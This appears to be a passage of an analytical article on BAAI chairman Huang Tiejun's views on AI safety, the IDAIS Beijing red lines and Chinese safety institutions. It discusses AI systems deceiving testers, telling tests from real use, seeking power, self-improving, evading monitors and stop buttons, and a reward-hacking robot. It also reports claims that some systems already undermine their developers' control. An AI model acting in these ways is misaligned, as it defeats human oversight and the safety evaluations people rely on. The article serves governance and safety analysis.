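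In mid-2025 Huang went further and claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, and the dates support that view. A six-month pause beginning in March 2023 would have ended that September, almost two years before he spoke. The letter may have made some developers more cautious, but OpenAI kept building bigger and more capable models. It released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest chat model yet, and GPT-5 followed that August. Logogram thinks OpenAI held back the name GPT-5 because it feared that a modest improvement would disappoint people.

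In the same 2025 interview, Huang rejected slowing down. Asked whether making AI more capable contradicted making it safe, he replied that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, a play on the Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, which literally means "spear-shield". He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic.

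Equal investment and stronger shields fit together easily, but both are harder to reconcile with a pause. The best argument that Huang has been consistent is that a pause gives the shield-makers time to catch up, and the 2023 letter did ask developers to spend the six months on shared safety rules. But in 2025 he presented shields as the alternative to slowing down. Logogram found no sign that he had renounced the pause, and notes that a pause may not weaken existing AI but does interrupt work on making it more powerful. He seems to have changed his emphasis without explaining why.

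Huang's proposal is also more persuasive as an answer to misuse than to AI escaping human control, the risk that worries him most. If criminals use AI to find weaknesses in software, defenders can use AI to repair them first. But a shield against AI that escapes control would probably contain AI that people understand no better than the AI it has to restrain.

### Uncontrollable AI and controllable robots

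At the 2026 BAAI Conference, Huang and Wang Jian discussed the risks of AI agents and the future of people and AI in a live podcast, "A Decade Ahead of the Curve", according to a BAAI press release carried by Barchart (2026). The next day, Huang told reporters that AI's self-improvement was "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), as quoted in 智东西's introduction to the interview. 智东西 also reports that he warned against exaggerating the danger. Members of a panel that included BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, were more optimistic. According to Barchart, they agreed that self-evolving AI might become a catalyst for further progress.

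Yet in the same session with reporters, according to 智东西's edited transcript, Huang said that BAAI would never let machines do as they please. He said people can monitor and control a robot's perceptions, movements and changes of state at every step. Because a robot runs on chips and software, he thought its chain of behaviour was clear and would not produce deep ideas such as deciding to attack. He described its intentions as completely transparent and said people can intervene at each calculation, just as they can stop a person who has not yet acted.

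This conflicts with his own view of AI as a black box. Engineers can record every number inside a robot's neural network and still not know what the robot intends, just as they could record a whole brain and not know the person's plans if they couldn't interpret the recording. A stop button works only if somebody knows when to press it. Huang's point about speed makes that harder to judge, because no human supervisor can follow calculations that run thousands of times faster than thought. An automatic monitor could keep up, but people would then have to trust the monitor.

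His statements are easier to reconcile if the assurance covers only today's robots, which do limited jobs under rules that people set. A factory can fence off a robot arm and cut its power without understanding its neural network. On this reading, people keep control until machines surpass them physically or begin to redesign themselves. But Huang did not limit the assurance in this way, and he gave it when asked about robots built on world models, which BAAI hopes will cope in any situation.

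Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, proposed a different kind of safeguard in his opening lecture. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026) reports that he considered current methods based on feedback and correction ineffective. He wanted engineers to specify exactly what a program must do, write it, and prove mathematically that it meets the specification. He expected AI to supply the proofs. This could make the software around a model, including its shutdown mechanism, much more reliable. It would help much less with the model itself, because nobody has a precise specification of what it means for an AI to do only good for people. Diffie was not confident of permanent human control either, and predicted that machine intelligence would run the world by 2050.

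### Parents, children and rational coexistence

Since Huang does not expect control to last, he hopes for coexistence. According to 任, he compared people and AI to parents and children, who may quarrel but remain closely bound. He said it should be possible to find a way for the two to coexist rationally (理性共存). According to 智东西's summary, he also said that consciousness in the narrow human sense has not appeared, but that AI already responds in ways that resemble consciousness. Such behaviour is weak evidence of experience in a system trained on human writing, because that writing is full of people describing what they feel. For coexistence, the behaviour may matter more than the experience, since an AI that acts as if it wanted something can come into conflict with people even if it feels nothing.

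Wang Jian did not fully accept the comparison with parenthood. According to 任, he said that people should not be too arrogant and that they have been afraid of every new technology. He thought that early humans feared fire at least as much as people now fear AI, and that the discovery of fire was at least as important. The charge of arrogance is fair, because parents come first and are used to being in charge, while AI may never accept humanity in that role. The comparison with fire is less convincing, because fire can spread out of control but does not learn how people put it out. Past fears are also weak evidence about this one, since people were sometimes right to be afraid and learned to live with fire only by taking precautions.

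The comparison to a child has another weakness. Parents cannot control a grown child, but they can usually count on a shared human nature and years of upbringing. An AI lacks both unless people find a way to provide them. Huang and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that the human way of acquiring values was extremely difficult to reproduce, and he has not since offered a method for doing so.

He did offer a reason for hope. According to 智东西's summary, AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two may be able to coexist rationally. These different needs reduce competition but do not remove it, since power stations and farms both use land and water. A stronger reason for coexistence, for now, is that AI depends on people to build and run the power supply. By Huang's timetable, that dependence could begin to disappear around 2035, when he expects machines to surpass people at physical work.

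## The Beijing red lines and BAAI's part in AI safety

In March 2024, Huang signed a statement that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval. Two years later, he called AI's self-improvement "not controllable". The statement came from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a text and sign it. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

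### The meeting in Beijing

BAAI was the local partner for the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was already linked to the series through its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed the Oxford statement. The organisers' account, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants, along with governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua. It also describes Huang as BAAI's current chairman, so he had taken over from Zhang by then.

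The scientists spent the first day discussing research plans and possible regulation, then agreed on the statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers wrote that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but named none of them and reported no commitment. The session is good evidence that the group had access to government, but it does little to show that the group changed anyone's policy.

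AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reported 24 signatories. Three came from BAAI: Huang, Zhang and the institute's president, Wang Zhongyuan. The list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also includes ByteDance's head of research and Zhipu's chief executive, but nobody from an American AI company, so the developers of the most capable models at the time had not signed.

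### Five lines and how to test them

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits and leaves room for more.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a tester has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | What counts as approval |
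| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How to catch a system that hides well |

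The cyberattack line is probably the easiest to test. Engineers can build a copy of a company's network, run an AI agent against it and estimate the damage. For weapons, testers usually give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then compare how they do on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 10 people in 100 succeed without the model and 15 with it. The model has raised the success rate by half, or by five percentage points, and the statement does not specify which figure matters or how large it must be.

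The red line on power seeking is harder to apply because it depends almost entirely on the word "unduly". An agent that rents extra computers to finish a job may be doing what its user wants. If it quietly keeps them afterwards, it probably isn't, but many cases will fall in between. The red line on self-improvement is difficult because it depends on human approval, which is not a property of the AI system. An engineer can formally approve an AI's new training method without understanding it, and so have little control over it.

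Deception is the hardest red line to measure, because a system that could consistently mislead its testers would pass the tests for all five lines. A regulator would therefore learn much more from a system failing such a test than from one passing it.

### Registration, audits and proof

The statement asks governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration is meant to let each government see which advanced systems are in its territory and stop dangerous ones from spreading. The statement does not give a figure for either threshold.

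The main sanction is commercial. An international audit would determine whether a country's regulations met a global standard, and the country's access to world markets would depend on the result. The audit would examine individual models only indirectly. The threat of losing market access could put real pressure on a country whose companies want to sell abroad. But the United States and China would each have to let outsiders judge its regulations, and shut out the other's products if the other failed the audit.

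Developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Testing alone gives limited assurance. If a model breaks a rule in 0.3% of cases, there is still about a 5% chance that 1,000 independent tests will find no violation (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A clean result therefore leaves open a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart.

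The signatories also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. If institutions published the figures, outsiders could check a signatory's conduct against this clause more easily than against any other, though the clause would not enforce anything on its own. Huang's separate call to invest as much in handling risks as in development is stricter, since it implies half of the total.

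### What BAAI signed afterwards

BAAI's presence in the series peaked in Beijing.

| IDAIS meeting | Signatories from BAAI |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Venice, September 2024 | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | None listed |
| London, April 2026 | Not established |

The Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states, fuller safety guarantees and research into verifying them. In Shanghai, the signatories warned that some AI systems already undermine their developers' attempts to control them, and called for safety evaluations, verifiable red lines and systems designed to be safe from the start. The London statement warned that groups with minimal means would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within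 a year, and urged governments to prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in full.

There is too little evidence to conclude that Huang lost interest after Beijing. Institutions tend to be best represented at meetings they help to host, and the local partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, took part in Shanghai but is not among the signatories, so a missing name does not prove that someone stayed away. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders of the series and mentions "numerous other" researchers, so it is unclear whether BAAI took part in London.

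Huang also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists him, as BAAI's chairman, among the initial supporters, and BAAI signed as an institution. This makes it less likely that he signed the Beijing statement only out of courtesy as a host. But supporters of the Global Call take on less than signatories of the Beijing statement did, because the call doesn't commit them to any particular red lines and addresses its demand to governments.

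The later IDAIS statements also suggest that AI was approaching the Beijing lines, or had reached some of them. According to the London text, some AI systems can carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. These abilities are very close to what the cyberattack line forbids. The text also reports "substantial virology uplift" from AI in controlled studies. Writing a virology protocol is different from designing a weapon, but the weapons line also uses the word "substantially", and nobody had defined in advance how much help would cross it.

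### Safety at the BAAI Conferences

BAAI has done more to bring AI safety to a Chinese audience through its annual conference. In June 2023 it held a forum on AI safety and alignment, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke by video. He said aligning advanced AI would need the best minds in the world and asked Chinese researchers to contribute, then took questions from Zhang Hongjiang. Russell argued for machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has misjudged its task. Russell also held a public discussion with Yao.

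Hinton's closing talk bore most directly on Huang's own work. Hinton had been looking for ways to run neural networks on low-power analogue hardware, as the brain does, but had come to think that digital computers have a decisive advantage. Many identical digital copies of a network can learn from different data and pool what they learn by averaging their parameter changes, whereas people have to pass on knowledge a sentence at a time. Hinton concluded that superintelligence might come much sooner than he had expected, and he was not confident that people could control it. Huang had spent years arguing for brain-like machines, so the talk was a challenge to his engineering as well as a warning. Huang himself made similar comments in 2023. Logogram reports that he thought AI already surpassed people in some narrow respects, such as having sensors more precise than human sense organs.

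At the 2024 conference, three months after the Beijing statement, Huang presented his scale of AI levels. At the 2025 conference, the speakers disagreed about what to do. Bengio warned about AI agents that pursue their own goals and proposed building a system that explains and predicts without acting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), distrusted calls for central control of AI and preferred decentralised cooperation. His position is hard to reconcile with the Beijing statement, whose red lines would need some global authority to enforce them.

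Huang chaired the opening of the 2026 conference, where safety was one topic among many, including world models, robots, education and computer hardware, according to Barchart. In his lecture, Whitfield Diffie argued for formal proofs and called for stronger confinement of AI agents, according to the technology site BestHub. Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton, warned about rewards that fail to capture what people want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for every piece of rubbish it picks up might learn to empty the bin and start again. The warning applies to Huang's plan for robots that learn through live interaction, because ordinary housework, unlike table tennis, has no score that can serve as a clear reward.

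### BAAI's own safety research

According to the newsletter Logogram, BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", and Huang's call for stronger shields does not seem to match how the institute uses its resources. The newsletter gives no count of papers or money, so this is a well-informed observer's impression.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) provide the best evidence on the other side. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which draws on dozens of interviews, they name BAAI among three Chinese institutions that have already done "substantial work on AI safety evaluations". Both judgments can be true, since an institute may test models without publishing much new research. Singer and colleagues also describe a very wide range of tests across the three institutions, from checking whether a model would help someone make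 dangerous chemicals to looking for output that China considers harmful to its national image. They add that the quality and nature of the work are sometimes unclear. One cannot say how far BAAI's testing supports the red lines without knowing how much of it concerns catastrophic risk.

BAAI's open releases raise a different problem. The Beijing statement calls for measures against the spread of "the most dangerous technologies", alongside broad access to the benefits of AI. BAAI's hundreds of millions of downloads do not breach this, because its widely used models mostly handle tasks such as text search and are far from the most dangerous. Open models also help safety work by letting outside researchers study the parameters directly. The problem would arise if BAAI built a much more capable general model, because no registry could recall it once people had downloaded it. The London statement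 describes current safeguards on such models as "fragile and routinely bypassed", and recommends removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data and delaying release where testing warrants it. To follow that advice, BAAI would have to depart somewhat from its practice of releasing most of its work openly.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the natural comparison, as another state-backed institute whose head talks about safety. Zhou's "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. In principle this is close to Huang's call for equal investment, but the two institutes differ in their output. Logogram credits the Shanghai laboratory with one of the largest and best clusters of safety research in China, including much of the best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. But it also finds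 that SafeWork-R1, which the laboratory presents as a model made safe by design, does not obviously differ from models trained in the standard way.

Both institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The association is centred on Tsinghua, which supplies its address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network that mainly represents China abroad and, when they wrote, did not test models itself. The three experts they identify as its leading figures, Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, had all signed the Beijing statement. BAAI thus helped to host people who later shaped China's official voice on AI safety, though this does not show that the Beijing meeting led to the association. Beijing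 also has a separate safety body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House and about three months before the Global Call's deadline. BAAI is in an awkward position in any such exchange because it wants to connect the two countries' scientists but is on an American trade blacklist.

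### How Western analysts read the signatures

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes statements by Chinese scientists as grounds for hope. It cites Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council that people have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, as well as his signatures on the 2023 pause letter and a statement on extinction risk. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners in China. The quotations are real, but a collection of encouraging remarks cannot show how common such views are.

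Singer and colleagues think the leading experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports the association mainly to take part in global discussions. This is persuasive because a government can find sincere scientists useful without sharing their fears. BAAI also benefits from its international role, which it cited when protesting against the American trade listing.

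Logogram considers it plausible that some Chinese experts speak about AI safety to place themselves in a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", especially if their interest is recent and shallow. It rejects the idea that the statements are mainly meant to fool foreigners, since most of its sources are in Chinese and come from events for Chinese audiences. That argument fits Huang's speeches and his writing since 2015 better than it fits the Beijing statement, which its organisers published in English and promoted abroad.

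But sincere concern need not lead to much safety research. Huang has also described the "core mission" of AGI as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines spreading into space while people watch over the Earth. Logogram suggests that he may think utopia is more likely than doom. If so, he could mean the warnings he has signed and still think BAAI's money is better spent on building AGI.
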